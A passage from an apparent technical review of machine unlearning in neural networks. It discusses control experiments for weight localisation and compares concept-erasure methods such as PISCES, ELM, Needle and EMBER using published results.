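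A control has a capture fraction of its own, and the excess over control is the edit's C minus the control's C. In the earlier example, the original model scores 0.80, the reference 0.30 and the edited model 0.45, so C = 0.70. If the control scores 0.65, its C is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 and the excess is 0.40. The original score cancels out of the difference:

$$\text{excess}=\frac{\text{control score}-\text{edited score}}{\text{original score}-\text{reference score}}=\frac{0.65-0.45}{0.80-0.30}=0.40$$

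An edit without the special feature would therefore have achieved 0.30 of the 0.70, which leaves 0.40 attributable to the feature. A different random draw of weights would give a different control score, so a control needs several runs. A later section discusses how many.

### Why noise of equal norm can be too easy to beat

Suppose a concept occupies k directions in a d-dimensional activation space, and a targeted edit changes activations only along those directions. How much of a random change lies along them?

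Let u be a random vector of length 1 with no preferred direction. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, so each averages 1/d. We can rotate the axes so that the first k of them span the concept's directions, and the rotation doesn't affect the distribution of u. If P is the projection onto those directions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Pu\rVert^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[u_i^2\right]=\frac{k}{d}$$

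For k = 10 and d = 4,096, this is about 0.0024, so about a quarter of one per cent of the noise's squared length lies in the concept's subspace. To match the targeted edit there, the noise would have to be about 20 times as long, which might break the model.

Rank, the number of independent directions in which a weight change acts, causes a similar problem. A rank-one change of norm 1 can alter a layer's output by as much as the full length of the input. Noise of the same norm spread over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can alter it by only about 3% of that length, because a d by d noise matrix of norm 1 multiplies an input's length by at most about 2/√d.

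An edit that outperforms noise of equal norm has passed an easy test. Little of the noise falls along any small set of directions, so an edit aimed at the wrong concept could outperform it too. A harder control is noise of the same rank as the edit, added in the same layer and confined to directions the model uses on ordinary text.

### When subtraction is unsound

The excess is only meaningful if the edit and its control do similar damage. Suppose the edit with C = 0.70 lowers the retain score from 0.90 to 0.80, while the control with C = 0.30 lowers it only to 0.88. The control's C may be lower only because the control is a gentler edit. Training it for longer, until its retain score is also 0.80, might raise its C to 0.70 and eliminate the excess. Conversely, a control that reduces the model to gibberish has a high C, and subtracting that value can make a precise edit look worthless.

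Overshooting also makes subtraction unsound. If C is 1.7 for the edit and 1.0 for the control, subtraction favours the edit by 0.7, even though the control matches the reference score exactly.

When the retained scores differ, it is better to run both edits at several strengths and compare their forgetting at the same retained score. The retained score is one of several things that a control can match:

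| What to match | What could otherwise explain the difference |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | One edit had more weights to work with |
| Norm of the change | One edit pushed harder |
| Rank of the change | One edit concentrated its push in fewer directions |
| Layer | One edit acted at a more sensitive depth |
| Data | One edit saw more examples |
| Steps | One edit trained for longer |
| Retained score | One edit did more collateral damage |

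Matching everything at once is often impossible, because two edits with equal norms can have different effects on the retain set. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore matches one quantity at a time when it compares FRP and SP, two unlearning methods that delete weights. When both delete the same share of the weights in the MLP blocks, where each layer is thought to store facts, extraction strength on the forget set is 2.6 to 4.0 times lower with FRP. But FRP also does more damage at that share, so the paper adds a comparison at equal utility. It also compares edits whose norms differ by at most 3%, to test whether extraction strength is lower with FRP only because FRP moves the weights further.

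### Random weights against chosen weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the random-weights control on three published localisation methods. They used a Llama model with eight billion weights and an OLMo model with seven billion, with 10% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark as the forget set.

They chose which weights to edit in units called value vectors. An MLP computes a weighted sum:

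$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

The value vectors v_i are rows of the weight matrix, and the coefficients m_i depend on the input x. On a common account of how models store facts, text about an invented author makes some coefficients large, and the matching value vectors then add information about that author.

The three methods score these vectors differently. Activations multiplies the size of a vector's coefficient on forget text by the vector's length. MemFlex gives high scores to vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from their gradients on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much a vector contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interference with the retain set. Lee and colleagues applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors under each method and to three random draws of 10%.

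They compared the results over a range of strengths. For each edit, they set the learning rate so that the edited model had forgotten nearly everything without collapsing, then mixed its weights with the original's:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{edited}}$$

Raising α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models between no edit and the full edit. Two measures summarise them:

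- **AUES** is the area under a curve that plots extraction strength on the retain set against 1 minus extraction strength on the forget set. An edit that erased the forget answers and left the retain answers alone would score close to 1. An edit that damaged both equally would trace a straight diagonal, with an area of 0.5 if the original model knew both sets perfectly and less if it didn't.
- **MU95** is the forget quality at the point where model utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. Here too it is a base-10 logarithm, on which the usual threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3.

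| Choice of value vectors | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors have the best value in every column. On Llama, their AUES is only 0.004 above WAGLE's, which is less than the standard deviation between random draws (0.005), so this comparison is a tie. On OLMo, the gap to the best localised method is 0.040, far more than the variation between draws. The localised edits have no standard deviation, so we can't tell how much their scores would change if the training were repeated. These results suggest that localisation didn't help in this experiment and probably hurt on OLMo.

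The control matched the number of weights, the data and the number of passes through it, and MU95 compares all the edits at equal utility. The control didn't match the learning rate, which was six times higher for the random vectors than for Activations and WAGLE. Mixing makes this mismatch less serious because it compares the edits over whole ranges of strength, but they could still have moved the weights by different distances.

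Lee and colleagues checked WAGLE in three more ways on Llama. Its AUES was slightly higher than the random control's with only 5% of the vectors (0.526 against 0.521) and with RMU in place of NPO (0.498 against 0.493). But its MU95 was lower in both tests, clearly so in the 5% test. In the third test, they followed WAGLE's original procedure, which selects individual weights and edits the top 80% of them. WAGLE scored 0.532 and the random control 0.536. This is a weak test of whether location matters, because a random 80% of the weights includes on average four fifths of the weights WAGLE picked.

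The whole experiment is also limited because, at 95% utility, every edited model was still easy to distinguish from the reference (an MU95 of −14 corresponds to a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴). The AUES values are not far from what an edit with no selectivity would score. Choosing the weights well might matter more for an edit that can already separate the forget authors from the others.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

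The localisation methods may have failed simply because they picked the wrong vectors. Lee and colleagues removed this uncertainty by deciding in advance where the knowledge would be:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This model is the reference.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the reference on the forget set, updating only those vectors. Everything the model learned from the forget set was now due to changes in a known region.
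3. They picked another 10% from outside that region. Then they ran the same unlearning edit twice, once on the known region and once on the other.

If location matters, editing the known region should give a better trade-off than editing another region of the same size. The repeated comparison used five random seeds, two models and four unlearning objectives: NPO, RMU, a version of gradient ascent weighted towards words the model is confident about, and a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know". Two measures for each combination of model and objective gave 16 comparisons. The known region had the better average in nine and the other region in seven, with p-values from 0.31 to 0.72. With NPO on Llama, for example, AUES was 0.619 for the known region and 0.625 for the other.

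Lee and colleagues also replaced the unlearning objective with a more direct one, training the vectors in each region to make every MLP's output match the reference's. On Llama, training vectors outside the known region reproduced the reference's outputs about as well as training the vectors that held the knowledge. They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for a model to forget, because a change elsewhere can compensate.

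### A failure to find a difference is not equality

As with forget quality, high p-values may only reflect a small experiment. The standard deviations allow a rough check. For NPO on Llama, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average AUES, with five runs in each average, goes from 0.026 worse for the known region to 0.014 better. That rules out a large advantage. For MU95, the interval goes from 1.6 worse to 3.4 better. In the first experiment, the random vectors beat the best localised method on Llama by 1.1, so the known region could have an undetected advantage three times that size.

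The p-values are another reason for caution, because all the points on a curve are mixtures of the same two models and so aren't independent. For AUES, Lee and colleagues swapped points between the two curves at random and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one. For MU95, they pooled the points from both curves and split them at random. These tests show whether two curves differ, but not whether the difference would hold with new seeds and new regions, which a claim about location depends on.

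With NPO on Llama, the known region's average MU95 is better by 0.89, and the average absolute gap between the regions is 0.90. If the second figure is an average over seeds, as its standard deviation suggests, the known region must have done better in almost every seed. On OLMo, both figures are 0.14, but the other region did better. So there may be real effects for particular models, but there is no sign that the known region has a general advantage.

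To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, called the margin. The researcher then uses the standard method, two one-sided tests, to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. If so, the two edits are equivalent within the margin. Lee and colleagues set no margin, so their results don't show that location has no effect, though they are good evidence against a large and general benefit from it.

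### LACUNA: does precise editing help after all?

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also planted knowledge in known weights, and concluded that precise editing makes forgetting stronger and more durable. They took 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, and split them into six groups. They assigned each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the weights that were allowed to store profiles. A share of 1% or 2% was too small for the models to memorise the details reliably. As training continued, text about a profile could change only its group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

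They then compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, a version of GradDiff that may change only the weights that hold the forget profiles. To measure precision, they asked how well the size or direction of each weight's change reveals whether the weight belongs to the forget groups. A precision of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for email addresses on the model with one billion weights:

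| Method | Forget answers still memorised | Retain answers still memorised | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

The memorisation columns use exact memorisation. OracleGrad's precision is high by design, since it can't change any other weights, so its other results are more informative. Its models forgot the most and kept the retain answers. It also did less general damage than SimNPO. On the seven-billion-weight model, OracleGrad lowered the MMLU score by 1.5 points and SimNPO lowered it by 28.8. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models briefly on details of other people and then questioned them repeatedly, OracleGrad's models leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO's models did equally well on phone and licence numbers.

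OracleGrad has no fair control, so its success may not contradict Lee and colleagues. It differs from SimNPO in its objective, its settings, and both the number and location of the weights it may change. Boglioni and colleagues don't report running OracleGrad's objective on an equal number of random weights, the kind of comparison Lee and colleagues made. Without it, nobody can tell how much of OracleGrad's success comes from the location of the weights.

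Some of the results agree with Lee and colleagues. For birth cities on the smaller model, MemFlex reduced memorised forget answers to zero and kept all the retain answers, although its precision was 0.501. An edit can therefore change what the model answers without concentrating on the weights that hold the knowledge. However, MemFlex left the model much less confident about the retain answers, whose average probability was 34%, compared with almost 100% after OracleGrad.

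The two experiments also set up different problems. Lee and colleagues trained all the weights on the retain set, so the known region also holds retain knowledge, and editing it can damage that knowledge. In LACUNA, the retain profiles are stored in other weights, which OracleGrad does not edit. Location could therefore matter in LACUNA but not in Lee and colleagues' models. Boglioni and colleagues also made selective forgetting easier by always using different types of detail for the forget and retain sets, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep. They did this because some methods forgot poorly when both sets contained the same type. TOFU's forget and retain questions, by contrast, are of the same kind.

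Ordinary training does nothing to keep facts in separate weights, so a normally trained model is probably closer to Lee and colleagues' case, although their confined storage is also artificial. Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge may not be very localised in normally trained models. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights from the start.

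### The best place to edit may depend on the method

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, distinguish where a fact is stored from where to edit. They planted 36 synthetic facts through known sets of weights. Their localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But the set that held the fact was the better one to edit for only 17 of the 36 facts. For 35 of them, it was better to edit through LoRA, which trains only small low-rank matrices added to the model.

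The figure of 17 is about what chance would give, and it follows from LoRA's dominance. If about half of the facts entered the model through LoRA, and LoRA was nearly always the better route for removing a fact, then where a fact was stored would match the best route for removing it about half of the time. The experiment shows that one way of editing was better almost regardless of where the fact was stored, but it does not show that the choice among otherwise similar weights is irrelevant.

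Qian and colleagues then ranked weights by predicting how the actual unlearning update would change the forget and retain scores. The sets of weights they picked for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members. If the predictions are sound, the best location for forgetting a fact depends on the training objective.

Their full method, which uses this ranking, scored higher on LACUNA than selected rival ways of choosing weights in all six comparisons with NPO and SimNPO. All the methods could change the same number of weights. But the full method can also revise its choice late in training by running up to five continuations to the end and keeping the one with the best final score. The rival choices stay fixed, so part of the advantage may come from the extra search.

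Claims about location can also rest on very small differences. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) ranks a model's blocks of weights and edits the highest-ranked ones to remove mathematical reasoning skills. The model solved 37 of 150 forget problems after the top 96 blocks were edited, and 39 after the top 104 were. The paper's conclusion is that the choice of blocks matters and their number doesn't. A difference of two problems is too small to support this, and the model solved 44 when only the top 32 blocks were edited, so the number does seem to matter. The fair control would be to edit 96 blocks picked at random.

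### Why different weights can give the same result

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control for SalUn on small image classifiers. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, then made it forget one class by training it to give that class random wrong labels. One edit changed the half of the weights that SalUn selects, another changed a random half, and a third changed all of them. All three edits used the same objective, learning rate and number of passes. They repeated this for all ten classes and three seeds.

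All three edits reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Habbati and colleagues then averaged each network's internal features for five photographs from the forgotten class and checked how often other photographs of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes. The rate was 93.2% after SalUn, 93.9% after the random half and 93.6% after the full edit, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained without the class.

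Habbati and colleagues did test for equality. They chose a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, slightly above the ordinary variation between seeds, and two one-sided tests showed that all three edits were equivalent within that margin. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the gap between SalUn and the random half was 1.2 points, but the results varied so much between classes that the test could show neither a difference nor equivalence. They estimate that the test would have needed about 40 forgotten classes instead of the ten they used.

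The three choices of weights gave similar results, but all three left the class almost fully recognisable inside the network. Before any edit, the network scored 94.3% on this test, so the edits had hardly changed what it measures. With a training objective that did remove the class, the results might depend more on which weights were edited.

Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to where the gradient's energy lies. About 92% of the forget gradient's energy is in the last parts of the network before anyone selects any weights, so every edit acts mainly there. The retain gradient has about 95% of its energy in the same parts, so a high energy share doesn't show that those weights are specific to the forgotten class. The network's shape also contributes to the tie, because the final block and the output layer hold three quarters of the weights and a random half therefore includes many of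 them.

The claim that SalUn picks much the same weights for every class is less convincing. The selections for two different classes share about 57% of their weights, only a little more than the 50% that two random halves would share. A stronger result is that the selection for a class overlaps just as much with a selection based on the retained classes as with the selection for another class.

Habbati and colleagues also forced the edit into the early parts of the network, which hold a quarter of the weights and which gradient-based selection mostly avoids. Accuracy on the forgotten class still dropped to between 0% and 4%, although the training took longer. But on the set with 100 classes, the feature test gave 59.0% after the early edit and 25.5% after SalUn, compared with 25.4% for the retrained network. The edit's location greatly affected this internal measure but not the network's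 answers. Although SalUn's score was close to the retrained network's, neither edit removed the forgotten class, because a simple classifier trained on the network's features could still pick it out. They studied one small type of image network, and gradients may be distributed differently in language models.

### Matching the number of examples

The feature credited with an edit's success can also be the choice of data. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, observe that a model can infer a deleted fact from others. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still retain the fact that both are children of Arthur Weasley. Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for such chains of supporting facts, then adds a small selection of facts to the forget set to break every chain it found. It favors facts the model holds with less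 confidence, on the assumption that removing them does less damage.

They tested it on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. The forgetting score measures how far the edit has broken the supporting chains. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong, and as partly broken if the model becomes less confident. Local utility is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model still answers as it did before the edit.

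DUMIC scored higher than an ordinary edit on the 100 target facts alone, but it had 236 forget examples on the Qwen model. Wang and colleagues therefore expanded the ordinary forget set to 236 examples as well:

| Training objective | Forgetting, ordinary, 100 examples | Forgetting, ordinary, 236 examples | Forgetting, DUMIC, 236 examples | Local utility, ordinary, 236 examples | Local utility, DUMIC |
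|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 | 0.857 | 0.745 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 | 0.863 | 0.781 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 | 0.924 | 0.891 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.817 | 0.780 |

Between a third and three quarters of DUMIC's original advantage came from having more examples. The rest, a gain of 0.033 to 0.167, remains after the number of examples is matched. Some of this remaining gain follows from the design of the score, which is based on questions about supporting facts that DUMIC, unlike the ordinary edit, trains the model to forget.

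But local utility is lower with DUMIC under all five objectives, so the comparison controls for the data but not for local utility. When NPO is combined with retain training, DUMIC improves forgetting by 0.167 and lowers local utility by 0.033, which looks like a good trade-off. With gradient ascent, it improves forgetting by 0.055 and lowers local utility by 0.112. A stronger ordinary gradient-ascent edit, pushed until its local utility also dropped to 0.745, might have broken just as many chains.

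## Removing a concept directly from the weights: from a toy colour model to language models

In LACUNA, the experimenters decided before training which weights would hold each profile. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2026) also chose a location in advance. They removed the concept of red from a network that reconstructs colours, a task simple enough that they could calculate what an edit should do before making it.

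### Removing red from a colour network

The network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five coordinates. The network rescales these into a vector of length 1, and its decoder rebuilds the colour from that vector. Every colour is therefore a point on a sphere. During training, an extra loss term pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first axis. This took about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, according to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work.

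The mildest edit leaves the weights alone and subtracts the red component from each vector as the network runs. For a colour vector z on the red side of the sphere and a red axis r, both of length 1, the part removed has squared length

$$\lVert (z\cdot r)\,r\rVert^2=(z\cdot r)^2=\cos^2\phi$$

where φ is the angle between the colour and red. If the error grows in proportion to this squared length, orange should suffer somewhat and colours at right angles to red not at all. Pure red loses its whole vector, and a decoder with nothing to go on should produce middle grey. Red is (1, 0, 0) and middle grey is (½, ½, ½), so each channel is wrong by ½ and the mean squared error is ¼. The measured error was 0.28. Across all colours, the predicted pattern fitted the errors with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

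A permanent edit zeroes the weights that write and read the red dimension. In the same network, this also damaged cyan, and R² fell to 0.37. Zeroing a dimension deletes both ends of its axis, and training had not kept other colours off the opposite end.

Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained a second network with terms that pushed every colour off the red axis. These terms were strong at first and weak later, when the pull on red was stronger. Zeroing the red dimension of this network raised the error on red to 0.34 and did no measurable damage to cyan. R² was 0.98.

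The predicted error here is ⅓ instead of ¼ because the edit acts before the rescaling. Once the red coordinate is zero, almost nothing remains of a red input, and rescaling stretches the tiny remainder to length 1 in an effectively random direction. The decoder turns that into some ordinary colour. If each channel of this colour is a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-U)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[U^2\right]=\int_0^1u^2\,du=\frac{1}{3}$$

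so the expected error is ⅓ in every channel.

The geometry thus gives a target for the forgetting and a limit on the collateral damage without the need to train a reference model. But the target describes a network that guesses a random colour. A network that had never seen red might do better by extrapolating from orange and magenta. If it did, an error of 0.34 would mean the edit had gone too far.

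### Why language models offer no such prediction

The calculation worked because Fraser and Wielopolski knew where red was, that nothing else was there, and what the output should look like without it. We know none of this about a language model trained in the ordinary way. Training can split one concept over several directions or put several concepts in one. Information can also get around an edited layer, because a transformer (the usual design of language models) carries each token's vector past every layer and copies information between tokens. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists such bypasses among the open questions for using the method on transformers. There is also no equivalent of middle grey, because no formula gives the share of chess questions that a model would still answer correctly if it lost chess.

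Experiments on small networks show that an edit can change the output while leaving the stored knowledge almost untouched. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies any of several logical clauses, such as "x₂, x₄, x₅ and x₁₂ are all true". In these networks, each clause is visible as a group of large positive weights. They used gradient ascent until a network no longer detected one clause but still detected the rest. The weights for the erased clause had hardly changed direction. Their cosine distance from the originals was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

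Further training on only the other clauses then brought the erased clause back within 60 passes through the data in 46% of runs. After task arithmetic, it came back in 83% of runs. It never came back this way in a new network trained to imitate the original on data without the clause.

### ConceptVectors: finding weights by the words they promote

To check whether an edit changed the relevant weights in a language model, someone first has to find them. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for them among the value vectors, whose weighted sum is the output of an MLP block. They multiplied each value vector v by the matrix E that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The product Ev has one number per token, and the highest numbers are for the tokens that v makes more likely. For one vector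 in a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry".

That model and the OLMo model that Hong and colleagues also used each have 352,256 value vectors. They used a simple score to discard 30% of the vectors in each layer, asked GPT-4 to rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and reviewed the best candidates by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about the vector's concept but left answers about other concepts similar. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 105 vectors from Llama and 180 from OLMo.

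Standard unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but they changed the models' answers a great deal. Hong and colleagues compared each vector's 200 top tokens before and after an edit by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On Llama, the similarity stayed between 0.980 and 0.988 after gradient ascent, NPO and four related methods. The researchers then used BLEU, another measure of word overlap, to compare each model's answers to questions about the concept before and after the edit. Identical answers would score 1, and the edited models scored below 0.25.

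An unchanged vector doesn't prove that the model can still use the knowledge, since Lee and colleagues found that changes elsewhere can compensate. Hong and colleagues therefore tested ten Llama concepts with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a restriction. An edit by a version of GradDiff had lowered the concept vectors' average coefficient from 2.50 to 2.14. Two handwritten jailbreaks raised it to about 3.1, so the vectors still worked. A prompt in a language with little training data lowered it to 1.26, perhaps because the model draws on other vectors in that language.

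Hong and colleagues also edited the concept vectors directly. Their method, Needle, adds noise to the concept vector and then applies gradient ascent to that vector alone. The table compares Needle on Llama with NPO and MEMIT, which overwrites individual facts in the MLP weights.

| Edit | Jaccard similarity of top tokens | BLEU, questions about the concept | BLEU, questions about other concepts |
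|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT (version that makes the next word uncertain) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Needle changes one value vector and halves the score on the concept, but it also nearly halves the score on other concepts. The last column serves as a control, since it shows the effect of an edit aimed at another concept. Needle's drop of 0.538 exceeds that control by only 0.072, about 13% of the drop. For MEMIT, the share is about a third. BLEU compares wording, so part of each drop may come from rephrasing rather than lost knowledge.

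Hong and colleagues also report, in a single sentence, that ablating a random concept vector as a control leaves the target score close to 1, but they give no exact figure or spread. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.534 in the table unless the random ablation was gentler, for instance noise without the gradient ascent. A fair control would run all of Needle on randomly chosen vectors and report how much the scores vary.

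Needle was more selective in the jailbreak tests, which used ten concepts chosen to have little overlap. At settings where BLEU on the other concepts was 0.7 to 0.8, jailbreaks recovered at most 0.05 on the target concept from Llama models edited with Needle, and over 0.4 more from models edited with the other methods.

The selection of concepts favours Needle, however. The benchmark includes only concepts for which adding noise to one vector disrupted the model's answers, and Needle begins by adding the same noise. Its success shows that some concepts depend heavily on a single vector, not that most do. ConceptVectors therefore only partly measures how much a model forgot, by showing whether particular traces survive. It is less informative about collateral damage, because the other concepts in its tests aren't chosen to be close to the target.

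### ELM: why fluency needs its own test

*Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM) approaches the weights through the model's output. It comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. They use the language model itself to classify text as belonging to the unwanted concept or not, then train small low-rank changes to the weights that make such text less likely. They judge the result by three criteria:

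- **Innocence:** the model shows no trace of the knowledge.
- **Seamlessness:** it still writes fluent text, even when a prompt concerns the erased concept.
- **Specificity:** its other abilities are unharmed.

A model can meet the first and last of these and still fail on fluency. If it produces gibberish whenever someone mentions viruses, it will score at chance on multiple-choice questions about viruses, just as a model that had forgotten the subject would. MMLU won't reveal the problem either, because most of its questions concern other subjects and the model only has to pick a letter.

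*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* tests ELM's components on Zephyr, a seven-billion-weight model. A variant called "random erasing" scored 57.8% on MMLU, slightly above the 56.6% of full ELM, but its sample answer to a question about alphaviruses was a string of broken fragments. Full ELM replied "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", which is uninformative but grammatical. The variant's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, was 10.9, against 11.0 for full ELM. Even an average fluency score can miss such failures, so it is worth reading some of the answers.

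When the terms of ELM's loss were removed one at a time, the erasing term proved essential for innocence, and MMLU scores were lowest without the retain term. The fluency term mattered on Zephyr but was unnecessary on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights.

Random erasing is also the closest thing to a control in these tests. It left one hazardous-knowledge score at 57.9%, while full ELM lowered it to 29.7%, which suggests that ELM's objective matters. The tests lack a control that aims the same low-rank training at another concept. They therefore measure how much of the target knowledge the model stopped showing and what else it lost, but only partly address whether a comparable edit would have had the same effect.

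Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM is strongly robust to adversarial attacks. Further training is a harder test, and ELM did badly on it in the PISCES experiments.

### PISCES: splitting the weights into features

Deleting a whole value vector is crude, because one vector often serves several concepts and one concept is often spread over many vectors. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, try to remove only the relevant part of each vector. Their method, PISCES, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature is a direction that stands for one concept. The edit has four steps:

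1. **Split the value vectors into features.** The autoencoder learned from MLP outputs. Since these are weighted sums of value vectors, PISCES can apply it to the vectors themselves.
2. **Find the concept's features.** As in ConceptVectors, PISCES looks at the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The researchers then check the selected features by hand.
3. **Choose which value vectors to change.** If a feature f has strength m in a value vector and its greatest strength in any value vector is M, PISCES edits the vector when m ≥ τM. The threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. Editing every vector would do more damage, because the autoencoder reconstructs each one imperfectly.
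4. **Remove the feature.** PISCES changes m to −μM, rebuilds the vector and puts it back into the model.

The last step deletes the feature when μ = 0, and a larger μ also makes the vector suppress the concept's words.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, such as baseball, uranium and Harry Potter, from a Gemma model with two billion weights and a Llama model with eight billion. For each concept, they asked 50 questions that the model had to answer in its own words, and another language model marked the answers. They chose the best of 100 settings for every method on separate questions. Relearning consisted of further training on text about the concept, from which they had removed answers to the test questions. All results are percentages of the unedited model's score:

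| Model | Method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Following instructions fluently | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
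| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, edits facts one at a time. PISCES has the lowest concept score on both models, but its lead over the next-best method is less than one point, which is within the 95% margins of about three to four points. On Llama, it is level with RMU on similar topics and MMLU. Its advantage in specificity is clearer on Gemma, where it kept 84% of the score on similar topics, compared with 54% for ELM.

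The methods differ most after relearning. On Llama, the concept score rose to 65% of the original with PISCES and to 93% or more with every other method. On Gemma, MEMIT matched PISCES at 52%, but it had also reduced the MMLU score to 57% of its original value. A badly damaged model may be worse at learning anything, so resistance to relearning is only good evidence of forgetting if the model still performs well on other tasks.

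Models edited with PISCES also recovered much of the knowledge after relearning. If we assume a reference score of zero on these questions, the capture fraction falls from 0.92 to 0.35 on Llama and from 0.86 to 0.49 on Gemma.

The form of the question also matters. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) retested PISCES on eight concepts, using both free answers and four-option multiple-choice questions. They tuned PISCES for the multiple-choice questions. The capture fractions here use zero as the reference for free answers and 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, for multiple choice.

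| Model | Free answers, before and after | C | Multiple choice, before and after | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62.0% → 6.5% | 0.90 | 74.2% → 60.5% | 0.28 |
| Llama | 74.5% → 5.3% | 0.93 | 86.2% → 51.5% | 0.57 |

The edited models could still recognise many answers they no longer produced. This fits PISCES's method, which chooses features by the words they make more or less likely in the output.

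Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of features matters. On Gemma, concepts whose features matched them more closely had lower scores after the edit (a correlation of −0.72 over eleven concepts). But the concepts also differ in other ways, and the rival methods in the main comparison differ from PISCES in almost everything. A fair control would remove the same number of features belonging to another concept, at the same strength and from the same number of value vectors. Without that control, the PISCES results show clearly what the model stopped saying and what it kept, but not how much of the forgetting was due to the choice of features.

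### EMBER: editing the token embeddings

All these language-model edits concentrate on the layers that process text and pay little attention to the token embeddings. These are the vectors, one per token, that the model looks up before its first layer. Suslik and colleagues suspected that knowledge left there helps a model to relearn a concept. Their method, EMBER, works like this:

1. It takes 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from the rest of Wikipedia, and collects the tokens in them.
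2. It approximates each token's embedding as a sum of shared features, and allows each feature to appear in only 1% of the tokens.
3. It keeps features that are on average more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the others. A language model then checks that each feature's tokens fit the concept.
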